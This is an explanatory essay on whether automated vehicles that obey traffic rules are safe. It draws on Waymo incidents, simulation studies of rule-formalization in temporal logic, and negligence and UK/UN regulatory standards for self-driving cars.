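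The comparison is weak if "same situation" means that the imagined human also arrives beside the queue at 17 mph. It would then measure how well each driver responds once the child is visible, but not how each would have driven before that. An attentive person who saw children, a crossing guard and a line of cars outside a school might already have slowed down.

The approach speed can determine whether a human driver does better or worse than the software. Suppose the software reacted in 0.5 seconds and the human would have needed 0.8. Given Waymo's speeds and the braking assumed above, the girl would have been about 7.4 metres away when she appeared. A human driving at 12 mph would have stopped in 6.4 metres, but one driving at the 25 mph limit would have hit her at full speed, because the car would have covered almost 9 metres before braking began.

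| Driver | Approach speed | Reaction time | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, on its own figures | 17 mph | 0.5 s (assumed) | under 6 mph |
| Human, same approach speed | 17 mph | 0.8 s (assumed) | about 14 mph |
| Cautious human | 12 mph | 0.8 s (assumed) | no collision |
| Human at the limit | 25 mph | 0.8 s (assumed) | 25 mph |

The right human driver to compare with a Waymo depends partly on how people actually drive past schools. Riggs, a researcher quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, said that Waymos follow the speed limit, unlike many humans in a school zone, and that the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed. If he is right about typical drivers, the company's comparison may even make them look better than they are. That would still not answer NHTSA's question about appropriate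 caution, because driving more carefully than many speeding parents is a low standard.

Li and colleagues have a related worry about tests that compare automated vehicles with models of human drivers. These tests are meant to show that the software does better than people overall, and they may overlook cases where the software fails but a person would have succeeded. A comparison that fixes the approach speed could miss such a case.

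#### Where the investigations stand

Neither agency has published a conclusion. In early September 2026, the NTSB had not stated a probable cause, and its page still listed all aspects of the crash as under investigation. The NTSB intends to issue safety recommendations.

NHTSA's case is a preliminary evaluation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The agency asked Waymo how it maps school zones and determines their speed limits, and how its cars detect groups of children. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. NHTSA later opened a separate query into whether a software update had stopped Waymo's cars from illegally passing school buses. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* mentions the January crash in that context but reports no outcome.

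### Two lawful road users with different expectations

Some collisions happen even though everyone follows the rules and has a clear view. Suppose a traffic code lets pedestrians cross a street anywhere and sets no definite priority between pedestrians and cars away from marked crossings. A driver slows from 25 to 15 mph to look for a house number. A pedestrian at the kerb would have waited if the car had kept its speed, but he thinks the driver is letting him cross and steps out 6 metres ahead of it. The driver reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s², but the car still hits the pedestrian at about 6 mph.

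Both had reasonable beliefs and obeyed the code. Slowing down is usually safer, but here it misled the pedestrian. A program that checked only the car's speed and position would detect no problem until he stepped off the kerb.

Misunderstandings of this kind can arise wherever a code leaves people to work out the details. Chinese traffic law, for example, lets vehicles that have crossed the stop line continue when a light turns yellow, but it doesn't specify how quickly. When Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) translated the law into temporal logic in *LawBreaker*, they required a car on the line to be moving within two time steps and let users of their tool choose another number. Two manufacturers could choose different numbers and both obey this version of the law, but a human driver waiting to turn across their cars' path would not know which number applied.

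The same regulations tell drivers at a junction without signals or signs to stop, look, and let traffic from the right go first. If four cars arrive at once, one on each road, every driver has someone on the right, so strict compliance would keep them all there. In practice people sort this out with a wave or by edging forward, and two of them can each believe that the other has yielded. If they crash, they were not fully compliant, because whoever moves has technically broken the rule, but no one could have left the junction unless someone broke it.

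This mechanism is probably rarer than the others in cases where no one breaks a rule. Most traffic codes specify who has priority in most places, and when priority is clear, a crash usually means that someone failed to give way. The mechanism is also harder to document, because investigators can measure speeds and positions but have to ask people what they expected. The prediction errors in the IIHS analysis can't be used to estimate how common it is, because they include drivers who failed to foresee someone else's violation.

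### A lawful response that leaves the vehicle exposed

In November 2017, a self-driving shuttle in Las Vegas had been in service for less than an hour when a delivery truck backed toward it. The shuttle stopped and waited for the truck to get out of the way, but the truck driver hadn't seen it and kept reversing until the truck grazed its front bumper. Nobody was injured. Scientific American's essay raises the question of why the shuttle did not honk or back away. Its designers may not have programmed it to do either, or there may have been no room behind it.

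The truck driver caused this crash, so it resembles the one on Venice Boulevard, but it developed more slowly. An oncoming car that crosses the line leaves a fraction of a second to react, whereas a truck reversing at 2 mph from 9 metres away, to use invented figures, takes ten seconds to arrive. The shuttle probably had several seconds in which a horn or a short move backwards could have prevented the contact, but it stood still.

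Rules on speed, signals and right of way mostly prohibit actions, so a stationary vehicle satisfies nearly all of them. According to the essay, automated vehicles typically stop or pull over when they meet a situation they are not programmed for. Stopping is sensible when the danger is the vehicle's own movement, but it is a poor response when something else is moving towards the vehicle.

A formal distance rule doesn't solve the problem. As the truck backs up, the gap shrinks, and a literal check would record a violation by the shuttle even though only the truck was moving. Designers could add an exception for a vehicle that reverses towards the ego vehicle, much as existing formulas allow for one that has just cut in. The check would then no longer record a violation by the shuttle, but the rule still wouldn't require the shuttle to move.

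Sometimes avoiding a crash requires breaking a traffic rule. In the essay's example, a truck is driving the wrong way, and an automated car might try to change lanes but end up stopping. A person would take evasive action even if it meant changing lanes without signalling or driving onto the shoulder. China's regulations also contain provisions on reversing and using the horn, the two things the shuttle might have tried. A planner that rejects every rule-breaking trajectory may then have no way to avoid the collision.

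The Chandler simulation in which another vehicle rear-ended Waymo's car as it waited at a red light is also partly an example of this mechanism. The car had little choice, since a driver can hardly run a red light to escape someone approaching from behind. Better software would therefore help only some of the vehicles this mechanism covers, those that had a good alternative.

### What simulated tests can show

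Two studies of open-source driving software show why lawful collisions are hard to count even in simulation, where a program can check every rule at every moment of every run.

Sun and colleagues built LawBreaker to find situations in which driving software breaks the law. It uses a technique called fuzzing. The program first simulates random traffic scenarios and computes the robustness of each law. It keeps the scenarios that came closest to a violation and produces the next round by changing them slightly, such as by altering the positions and speeds of other vehicles, the time of day or the weather.

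LawBreaker tested two versions of Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, against 24 Chinese traffic laws and found violations of 14. Each version went through three scenarios four times, with 420 tests each time, for a total of 5,040 tests per version. Accidents happened in 77 tests of version 5.0 (about 1.5%) and 96 tests of version 6.0 (about 1.9%), or 173 in all. These rates don't apply to ordinary driving, because the program was searching for situations that cause problems.

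The Apollo car had broken a law in all 173 accident cases, but this doesn't rule out lawful accidents. Sun and colleagues count an accident only when it occurs in a run where Apollo broke a law, and their search favours scenarios close to a violation.

The violation caused the accident in some of these runs, but not necessarily in all of them. In one run, Apollo rushed through a yellow light although it had room to stop, and crashed. In another, it misjudged the distance to a large turning vehicle while overtaking, and accelerated into a collision. But the laws that Apollo broke in accident runs also include provisions on signals and warning lights. A car that failed to signal and then hit someone for an unrelated reason would count as a law-breaking accident, even though its trajectory might have broken no rule. The totals don't separate such runs from those in which the car ran a light.

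The tests also leave out most of the occlusion problem. Apollo's perception software was still under development, so Sun and colleagues gave Apollo the true positions of obstacles directly from the simulator. A child behind a van therefore could not appear without warning, as one did to the Waymo.

The comparison of the two versions is weak evidence that compliance and safety go together. Version 6.0 broke more laws and had more accidents than version 5.0. Sun and colleagues attribute this to more aggressive driving by a deep-learning model that had replaced hand-written decision rules. Such driving could plausibly increase violations and collisions separately, and two versions of one program are too few to tell whether it did.

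Li and colleagues tested four open autopilots: Apollo, Autoware, and those that come with the Carla and LGSVL simulators. They worked out in advance which situations would be hardest, rather than searching at random. They used three kinds of road situation: following a road with no crossing in view, merging into a lane where others have priority, and crossing a junction. In each, they placed one vehicle whose path might cross the tested car's, and another just beyond the point of conflict. They chose speeds and distances close to the limit of what the car could manage, given how hard it could brake and accelerate.

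Every test starts from a state in which at least one safe way of driving exists, so if an autopilot crashes, a better one could have avoided the collision. In the case of the swerving oncoming car, by contrast, a collision may be unavoidable whatever the software does.

All four autopilots had major defects. Li and colleagues attribute the accidents mainly to one kind of error, in which the autopilot approached a merge or junction carefully, then overestimated what the car could do and went ahead without enough room. Other defects made the cars so cautious that they would hold up traffic.

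Li and colleagues list accidents and traffic-rule violations as separate kinds of defect, but one run can contain both. A car that causes a crash by pulling out in front of a vehicle with priority has usually also broken the rule to give way. An accident while merging is therefore more likely to involve a violation than an accident on an open road, where the software may have kept to the speed limit but misjudged how quickly it could stop. Li and colleagues' method assumes that other vehicles obey traffic rules, so it leaves out collisions that start with another vehicle's violation.

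The sign tests of Smirnova and colleagues come closer to counting lawful collisions, though each test checked only one sign. A fuzzer such as LawBreaker could look for lawful collisions more directly. It already computes the robustness of every formalized law in each run, so its search could instead favour scenarios in which the gap to another road user shrinks to zero while the robustness of every law stays positive. Each collision it found would be one that the formalized rules do not prevent, and engineers could examine which of the four mechanisms caused it.

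## Which hazards do traffic codes and their formal versions leave out?

A hazard can be missing from a set of formal rules for three reasons. The traffic code may have no provision for it, so safety depends on whether the vehicle recognizes the danger by itself. The code may cover it only with a general clause, which a computer cannot check until somebody chooses numerical limits. Or the code may contain a specific rule that engineers have not formalized, which they can fix by writing the missing formula.

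| Hazard | Examples | Usual coverage in a traffic code | Usual treatment in formal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical conditions | ice, standing water, debris, smoke, fallen wires | general clauses, with specific limits for some weather | left out, or reduced to a figure for braking or visibility |
| Actors the rules do not bind | animals, small children | general clauses | left out; most formulas concern vehicles |
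| Cues that predict a hazard | a ball rolling out, an ice-cream van | no provision, or advice to take care | left out |
| Failures of the traffic system | a dark signal | often a specific fallback rule | left out where the formulas assume a working signal |

General clauses in laws for drivers use deliberately flexible terms, such as "reasonable care", so that they can apply to circumstances nobody foresaw. McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, contrast these clauses with the technical standards that manufacturers follow, such as those for brakes, which are exact and fairly easy to translate into code. They conclude that the rules easiest to formalize are not enough to secure compliance with drivers' broader duties. A formal rule set will therefore tend to be weakest on unexpected hazards, where the general clauses matter most.

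### Floods, ice and debris

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, drove into a flooded road during heavy rain, and Salado Creek swept it away. Crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). Another empty Waymo had become stuck in high water in the same city on 4 April.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, according to the recall report quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), their software "may allow the vehicle to slow and then drive into standing water" on faster roads. NHTSA's letter to the company, as summarized in IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026), also says that the software recognized the hazard and slowed the car. The sensors therefore worked at least in part, and the error was in the decision to continue.

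Checking the car's speed against the road's 40 mph limit would have missed this error. If the car slowed from 40 to 15 mph (invented figures) as it approached the water, it went from driving at the limit to driving 25 mph below it. If a barrier or sign had closed the road, the car would also have broken a specific rule by driving on. Without one, probably only a general duty to drive with care applied.

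Waymo's immediate response was to keep its cars away from floods. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), the company tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps on the day of the incident. In May it was still working on a full remedy. These restrictions work when someone can predict where the water will be, but a car that meets an unexpected flood still has to determine whether it can drive through. In Austin, cameras recorded Waymo cars driving onto a flooded street and stalling, and other motorists had to steer around them.

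For some bad weather, codes do contain exact rules. The German code sets a maximum of 50 km/h when fog, snow or rain reduces visibility to less than 50 metres. Article 81 of China's implementing regulation lowers the expressway limit in steps as visibility falls, down to 20 km/h below 50 metres. The German rule takes one line of temporal logic:

G ( visibility < 50 m ⇒ v(t) ≤ 50 km/h )

A car needs a reliable measurement of visibility to apply this formula, but the law already specifies the numbers. Water on the road is harder to cover with a formula because the danger depends on the water's depth, its current and the car. Smoke and fallen wires usually come under the general clauses too.

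The distance rules in the earlier sections apply to a vehicle ahead, not to debris, so a car that hits a piece of metal in its lane may satisfy all of them. The Los Angeles Times also reports that Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles in 2025 after a series of minor crashes involving obstacles in the road.

### Animals, children and signs of danger

Traffic rules coordinate people who know them, but a deer cannot learn to give way, and a small child may not yet understand a crossing. When either enters the road, having priority does not prevent a collision. McLachlan and colleagues include wild animals among the road users that drivers have to negotiate with. The problem also arises in cities. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo drew criticism after one of its cars killed a neighbourhood cat in San Francisco.

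Traffic codes mostly use general clauses to deal with road users such as children. The German code requires drivers to behave in a way that rules out endangering children, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake. This standard is demanding but specifies no speed or distance. A program applying this standard would also need to recognize who is a child and decide how far from the kerb a child must be before the car can keep its speed.

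Cues raise a further difficulty because they are often harmless themselves. A ball in the road does no damage to a car, but a child may run after it. The UK Highway Code recognizes one such cue. Rule 206 advises driving slowly past parked vehicles, especially ice-cream vans, because children may run out, but it leaves the speed to the driver.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a child runs out in 1 of every 50,000 passes of an ordinary parked van and in 1 of every 1,000 passes of a parked ice-cream van. At the same speed and with the same distance to react, the risk from a child running out is 50 times greater beside the ice-cream van. A formula that refers only to "parked vehicles" gives both passes the same result. An engineer could add a special limit for ice-cream vans, but would then also have to consider balls, loose dogs, school bags on the pavement and parked cars whose front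 wheels have just turned outwards. This list could be extended indefinitely, and some cues matter only in combination.

Driver licensing tests the ability to notice such cues separately from knowledge of the rules. In Britain, learners answer multiple-choice questions and take a hazard perception test, in which they watch video clips and click when they see a hazard developing. Earlier responses score more points, and candidates must pass both parts. Queensland, Australia, also has a hazard perception test.

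Researchers in both places have linked results on these tests to later crashes, which supports the idea of a distinct skill. But people who respond early may also drive more cautiously in general, so what they notice may not explain the whole difference in crashes.

### Dark signals and closed roads

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars treated the dark signals as four-way stops, and some stood idle at junctions. IBTimes UK reports that the cars stopped in traffic and caused gridlock.

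The rules did cover this hazard, since a dark signal usually has a specific fallback. Rule 176 of the UK Highway Code, for example, advises drivers to treat the junction as unmarked and proceed with great care. Treating it as a four-way stop is also a definite instruction that a computer can follow. But a four-way stop depends on drivers taking turns, which they may not do consistently when the signals have just failed, so a car that waits for a clear turn could wait a long time. The rule also applies to one junction at a time, so a fleet can follow it everywhere and still obstruct a city.

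A stationary car can endanger people without hitting them, and a collision count would not include that harm. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a press report of a Waymo that stopped illegally, blocked a road and hindered emergency crews.

Closed roads are different because the cars in the reported cases appear to have disobeyed specific instructions. In June 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026) described software that could take cars into closed construction zones at speed. The recall followed incidents in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. On 30 November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported recalls of all 4,488 Waymo vehicles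 after cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

Full compliance would have kept the cars out of the closed lanes, but it is hard to know which rules apply at a given moment. A police officer can overrule a green light, and a work crew can close a lane that was open an hour earlier. A compliance check that takes the road layout from a stored map could approve a trajectory into the work zone.

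### What published rule sets leave out

Three formal rule sets show how omissions arise when a traffic code is translated into software. Two cover German motorways. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues present nine rules in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), and Westhofen and colleagues describe a larger project in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer. The third set covers Chinese rules and comes from Yu and colleagues, whose classification of the implementing regulation appeared earlier.

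| Rule set | What it formalizes | Main omissions | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maierhofer and colleagues | 9 motorway rules | junctions; most effects of weather | they chose rules that apply often and combine several legal sources |
| Westhofen and colleagues | 111 of over 160 relevant rules, 62% of them completely | exact meanings for nearly 60 terms | about half of these terms are vague legal concepts |
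| Yu and colleagues | 5 expressway articles and the main rules at intersections | adverse weather on expressways; most other driving articles | they chose the most important and common rules as examples |

#### Nine German motorway rules

The nine formalized motorway rules are a sample from a longer list that Maierhofer and colleagues keep online. They include rules on safe distance, speed, unnecessary braking, stopping and forming an emergency lane in congestion. Maierhofer and colleagues assume a road with no intersections and with separated directions of travel.

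Weather affects two of these rules. A car must keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and it must be able to stop within its field of view. Both rules depend on how hard the car can brake, and the second also depends on how far it can see. The formulas can therefore account for ice or fog if someone supplies the right values for braking and visibility.

In their numerical tests, Maierhofer and colleagues used fixed values for the view (200 metres), reaction time (0.3 seconds) and maximum braking (10 m/s²). They set the highest speed allowed by the view at 50 metres per second (180 km/h), from which a car with that braking stops in about 140 metres. If ice reduces the braking to 2 m/s², the car needs about 640 metres, and it could stop within 200 metres only from about 100 km/h or less. A car driving at 150 km/h on that ice would satisfy the formula as tested but could not stop for an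 obstacle at the edge of its view. The parameters leave out the ice unless someone updates them as the road changes.

Two of the other rules would count a sensible response to a hazard as a violation. One forbids unnecessary braking. If there is no vehicle ahead, its formula classes any braking harder than 2 m/s² as unnecessary. Suppose a deer steps onto an empty motorway 80 metres in front of a car going 100 km/h. The car has to brake at about 5 m/s² to stop in time, which violates the rule. The rule's description in words allows for an "obstacle" in front, but the formula covers only vehicles.

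The other rule forbids stopping on the motorway unless the car is in congestion or the vehicle directly ahead is standing still. If no vehicle is ahead, a car that stops before a flooded stretch breaks this rule too. A court would probably not punish the driver, but the formula has no exception for flooding.

The tests could not expose this problem. Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 recorded vehicles, each for several seconds, and none of them stopped, so compliance with the stopping rule was 100%. About 63% kept a safe distance, 78% kept to the speed limit, and 37% obeyed every rule evaluated. Recordings of ordinary traffic can show whether a formula gives reasonable results in ordinary conditions, but they contain few of the rare situations in which an omission matters.

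#### A larger set with unfinished terms

Westhofen and colleagues, working with a vehicle manufacturer, a law firm and a software company, found over 160 rules relevant to motorway driving. About a quarter only define terms, and a few explain other rules or set priorities, so 111 needed their own formalization. The rules required more than 600 terms. The team assumed that a vehicle's sensors could recognize about half of these directly and defined the rest in logic as far as it could.

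German drivers must generally keep far enough back to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Legal experts could only partly define this rule because stopping distance depends on the road surface, the tyres, the weather, the temperature and other factors. The word "generally" also allows exceptions, and nobody can list them all in advance.

To solve this, the team wrote two versions of each rule, one to confirm compliance and one to confirm a violation. In their example, exceptions to the distance rule include vehicles in a convoy and cars moving off after waiting in traffic. A car outside a convoy that follows too closely at 5 metres per second fails the test for certain compliance. It also fails the test for a certain violation, which applies only above 10 metres per second, so the result is undecided. Leaving it undecided is more honest than forcing a yes or no, but a planner that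 requires a yes or no while driving still has to select one.

Even a complete definition depends on what the sensors recognize. In an example from Westhofen and colleagues, an engineer trains a perception system only on vehicles with tyres and road wheels, but a lawyer would also count rail vehicles as "vehicles". The car may then behave wrongly near a tram even if the formula is correct.

The 62% is a share of rules, so it does not measure how many hazards the formulas cover. An unfinished definition of stopping distance may matter in every winter storm, while a fully formalized lane-use rule may have little effect on safety.

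#### Chinese rules for good weather

Yu and colleagues divide the driving articles of the Chinese regulation into more than 90 clauses and rate how difficult each is to formalize. Clauses are harder to formalize when they apply only in narrow situations, involve other road users or contain vague thresholds. For expressways, Yu and colleagues formalize Articles 44, 47, 78, 80 and 82.3 as examples, covering only non-adverse weather. This scope excludes Article 81, so the formal version omits low visibility even though the code sets exact speeds and distances for it.

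*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) formalizes German rules for junctions with signals, with signs and with neither. A power cut can move a junction from one of these groups to another within a second. The rules define the meaning of green, yellow and red lights, but a dark signal shows none of these. The German regulation has a separate rule for junctions without signals or signs, but a monitor would need to detect the signal failure and switch to that rule.

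Where the law gives no number, Yu and colleagues estimate one from recorded driving. Chinese law, for example, requires drivers changing lanes not to affect vehicles already in the target lane. Drivers in the data usually entered the lane when the vehicle behind was 14 to 20 metres away, and most of those vehicles then slowed only gently. Yu and colleagues therefore set the minimum gap at 14 metres.

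But the recordings include slow, congested traffic. At 100 km/h, a car covers 14 metres in half a second. The monitor also requires cars to be at least 2.3 seconds from a collision at their current speeds, but two cars travelling equally fast always pass this test because the gap between them never closes. A car can therefore move in 15 metres ahead of another when both are travelling at 100 km/h and still pass the check. If it then has to brake for debris, the driver behind has very little time to react. A threshold based on normal behaviour reflects what drivers usually accept, including risks they take without noticing.

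### Monitoring 20 automated driving systems

Writing formulas by hand is slow, which explains some of these omissions. In an April 2026 study, Jian and colleagues tried to reduce the work with a language model. They divided four Chinese traffic laws and one national standard into 310 provisions, and described traffic scenes with 227 labels for features such as road type, markings, weather and other road users.

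The system retrieves a provision only if the scene has every label the provision requires. A rule about crossings in fog, for example, needs both a crossing and fog. The language model then converts the retrieved text into things the vehicle must and must not do.

Jian and colleagues tested this on a Chinese collection of 5,897 scenarios, which they reduced to 896 distinct combinations of labels. They scored the resulting requirements from 0 to 1 by their overlap in words with requirements that people had derived. The system scored 0.73 for required actions and 0.77 for prohibited ones, compared with 0.36 and 0.39 for the best alternative methods. This is a large improvement, but overlap in words is a rough measure of legal accuracy, because rules that protect different people, such as "give way to pedestrians" and "give way to vehicles", can share most of their words.

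Without the added system, the same language model did well on textbook questions from driving-licence exams but scored only 0.23 and 0.15 when it had to derive requirements from a scene. Its ability to answer questions about the rules was not enough for it to identify when a rule applied.

The researchers also used their system as a live monitor at a national competition for automated driving. Twenty systems from research institutions drove real vehicles on real roads through 15 scenarios, while a computer added virtual traffic. The monitor compared the movements of the test vehicle and the virtual road users with the legal requirements. Experts checked the results and found them accurate.

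More than half of the 20 systems failed to give way properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic at junctions without signals, and pedestrians at marked crossings. Seventeen crossed or straddled lane markings illegally. Jian and colleagues suggest that many systems represent other road users only as physical objects to avoid, not as road users who may have priority.

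These percentages count systems that committed at least one violation, without any rate per kilometre, and the designers built the scenarios to provoke violations. The percentages therefore do not show how often automated vehicles break the law in ordinary traffic. The competitors were also research systems, so the results may not apply to commercial fleets.

The study reports no collisions, near misses or estimates of risk. Crossing a solid line on an empty road and failing to give way to a pedestrian are both violations, but the results do not rank them by danger. The monitor also cannot detect a hazard for which it has no legal requirement. If a wire fell across the road, the system would still retrieve the ordinary provisions for that road. A vehicle that drove into the wire while in its own lane and below the speed limit could finish with no recorded violation.

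## What does the duty of care require of a driver who has broken no rule?

A driver who has obeyed every specific rule may still have to compensate the person he hits. He also has a duty to take reasonable care, and a court can find that he failed to do so even if he was driving at a legal speed, in the correct lane and on a green light. For example, a court could ask whether the Waymo in Santa Monica should have been going slower than 17 mph when it passed a school.

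### Negligence in one example

In the United States, most claims after a road crash allege negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. CALI's *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*, a casebook chapter, reprints a decision under which a claimant must prove that the defendant had a duty, that he breached it, and that the breach caused the injury.

Suppose a woman drives past an ice-cream van at 20 mph in a 25 mph zone, and a boy runs out 8 metres ahead of her. Given the reaction time and brakes assumed earlier, she hits him at about 12 mph. Her duty of care is easy to establish, because every driver owes reasonable care to other people on the road.

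The dispute will be about whether the driver breached the duty of care. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel et al., 2022) quotes California's standard jury instruction, which says that drivers must look out for pedestrians and control their speed. The notes to the instruction add that this duty extends beyond the vehicle code. A jury could decide that a reasonable driver would have slowed to 15 mph beside an ice-cream van, even though the limit was 25.

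The boy's lawyer must then show that the lower speed would have made a difference. At 15 mph the car would have stopped after 6.6 metres, so the breach caused the injury. If the boy had appeared only 4 metres ahead, a car travelling at 15 mph would still have hit him, with an impact speed of about 13 mph. The lawyer could argue only that the extra speed made the boy's injuries worse.

If a driver passes a van too fast and a boy jumps clear of her car, he has no injury to claim for, however carelessly she drove. A fleet of automated cars could pass thousands of vans too fast without giving rise to a negligence claim until one of the cars hit somebody.

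### What breaking or obeying a rule proves

The case changes if the driver was going 27 mph. Under section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), an influential summary of American law, breaking a statute without an excuse is negligence if the statute aims to prevent the type of accident that occurred and the victim is one of the people it protects. A speed limit meets both conditions for a child in the road, but a rule about vehicle registration would meet neither.

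Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a jury that finds a driver violated a traffic law does not have to decide what a reasonable driver would have done, because the legislature has already decided that. The claimant must still prove causation. In some places, CALI explains, a proven violation is only evidence for the jury to consider.

Complying with a statute helps a driver's case less than violating one hurts it. Under Section 16 of the Restatement, compliance is evidence of care, but a jury can still find that she should have taken further precautions. Lawyers trace the American approach to an 1892 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a railway whose train had killed a man at a street crossing.

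Courts treat a traffic rule as a minimum because the legislature sets it in advance for many roads and many kinds of weather. A driver who breaks the rule has usually been careless, but one who follows it may also have been, depending on facts the legislature could not know, such as the presence of an ice-cream van that might draw children into the road. A log with no violations is therefore useful evidence for the maker of an automated car, but not a complete defence.

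The law treats vehicle equipment similarly. Under a federal statute, meeting a federal safety standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". The Arizona Court of Appeals (2005) quoted this provision in a case against a manufacturer. However, a state cannot impose a duty that conflicts with the federal standard. *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* (Geistfeld, 2014) reports that many scholars consider the doctrines connecting statutes with negligence a muddle, so the boundaries are less settled than the basic asymmetry between breaking a rule and following one.

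### General clauses in traffic codes

A careless driver who has obeyed every specific rule may still be breaking one of the code's general clauses.

| Source | General duty | Otherwise lawful driving that may breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, Articles 7 and 13 | avoid behaviour likely to endanger people; be able to stop within the visible road and short of any foreseeable obstacle | taking a blind bend at the speed limit |
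| German road traffic regulations, section 1 | take constant care, show mutual consideration, and endanger nobody | keeping up speed past a child who is chasing a ball |
| German road traffic regulations, section 11 | give up priority when the traffic situation requires it | insisting on right of way against a car that is not slowing |
| Uniform Vehicle Code (a model for American state codes) | use "due care to avoid colliding with any pedestrian", whatever the other provisions say | driving on at a green light towards someone still crossing |
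| British Road Traffic Act 1988, section 3ZA | drive no worse than a "competent and careful driver" | driving at the limit in heavy rain |

The Vienna Convention requires member countries to conform their traffic codes to it, which partly explains why the clauses are similar. They differ in how much care they require and in what happens to a driver who doesn't meet the standard.

The German rule on priority requires a driver on the main road to brake if she sees a van approaching from a side road too fast to stop, even though she has priority. Under the same provision, a road user may rely on someone else giving up priority only after the two have reached an understanding. In the earlier example of the driver looking for a house number, the pedestrian who took her slowing down as an invitation to cross had no such understanding with her.

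German liability law sets a higher standard for collisions between vehicles. The keeper of a car is liable for the harm it does even if nobody was at fault, and must share the cost unless the accident was unavoidable. Courts ask whether an "ideal driver", someone considerably better than average, could have prevented the accident. They consider the driver's conduct before the danger arose as well as the reaction to it, because an ideal driver might never have got into the dangerous situation.

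Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this test in 1992 to a motorist who had broken no speed limit but had exceeded the recommended 130 km/h on a motorway. The court held that such a driver cannot call an accident unavoidable unless he proves that it would also have happened at 130 km/h, with comparably serious consequences.

*Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) quotes the definitions of careless and dangerous driving in British criminal law. Both use the standard of a competent and careful driver. Driving is careless if it falls below what one would expect of such a driver, and dangerous if it falls "far below" that and the danger would be obvious to such a driver. Neither definition requires a collision. The paper points out that a car that keeps to the speed limit and its lane in bad weather could still lead to a charge of careless driving.

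### Safe and legal as separate tests

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* treats safe driving and legal driving as separate requirements. The government may authorise a car to drive itself only if the car can do so both "safely" and "legally". Driving safely means reaching an "acceptably safe standard", and driving legally means having an "acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction", so a car could pass one test and fail the other. Neither test demands perfection, but a single infraction by an authorised car gives the government a ground to suspend or withdraw its authorisation.

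The definition of an infraction in section 44 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* blurs the two tests' apparent division between specific rules and the duty of care. An automated car commits an infraction if it does anything that would be an offence, or would lead to a penalty charge, if a person were in control. The assessor must assume that nobody can prove anything about that person's state of mind.

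Careless driving is an offence defined by how someone drives, not by what the driver intended. An automated car that passes a school too fast for the conditions would therefore probably commit an infraction even below the speed limit. If that reading is right, the legal test already includes much of the duty of care.

The safety test still covers more than compliance with traffic rules. The government must apply the test using a statement of safety principles, which aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to make roads safer. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) contains a draft with ten principles. The first is to follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, and others include responding to hazards "proactively", adapting to road and weather conditions, and behaving predictably.

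The sixth principle is that the vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to one group of road users. No ordinary traffic offence covers this. A fleet might reduce injuries overall but hit more cyclists than human drivers do, perhaps without making a single trip that a court would call careless.

The draft has no legal force yet. The government consulted on it from 17 June to 9 September 2026, according to its announcement, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). In October, *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, from the technology trade association techUK, said that the department would analyse the responses and that Parliament must approve the final text. Until Parliament approves it, the government cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act. The self-driving taxis that began carrying passengers in London in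 September 2026 have safety drivers.

The United Nations has adopted a similar standard. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. The draft, as quoted by the Department for Transport, requires automated vehicles to be no less safe than a "competent and careful" human driver. Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The department expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027. The international motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

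### Treating software as a driver

Approving a car for the road does not determine who pays after a crash. In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) propose that American legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver". An injured person could then bring a negligence claim against the manufacturer for the software's driving, much as they could against a human driver. Without this category, they might have to prove that the product was defective, which could mean a technical dispute about software.

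Widen and Koopman (2024), in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle*, draft a statute under which the computer driver is negligent if it takes less care than an attentive and unimpaired human would in similar circumstances. A court would ask whether a person who drove past the ice-cream van in the same way would have been negligent. It would not have to decide how the software works or what it "knew".

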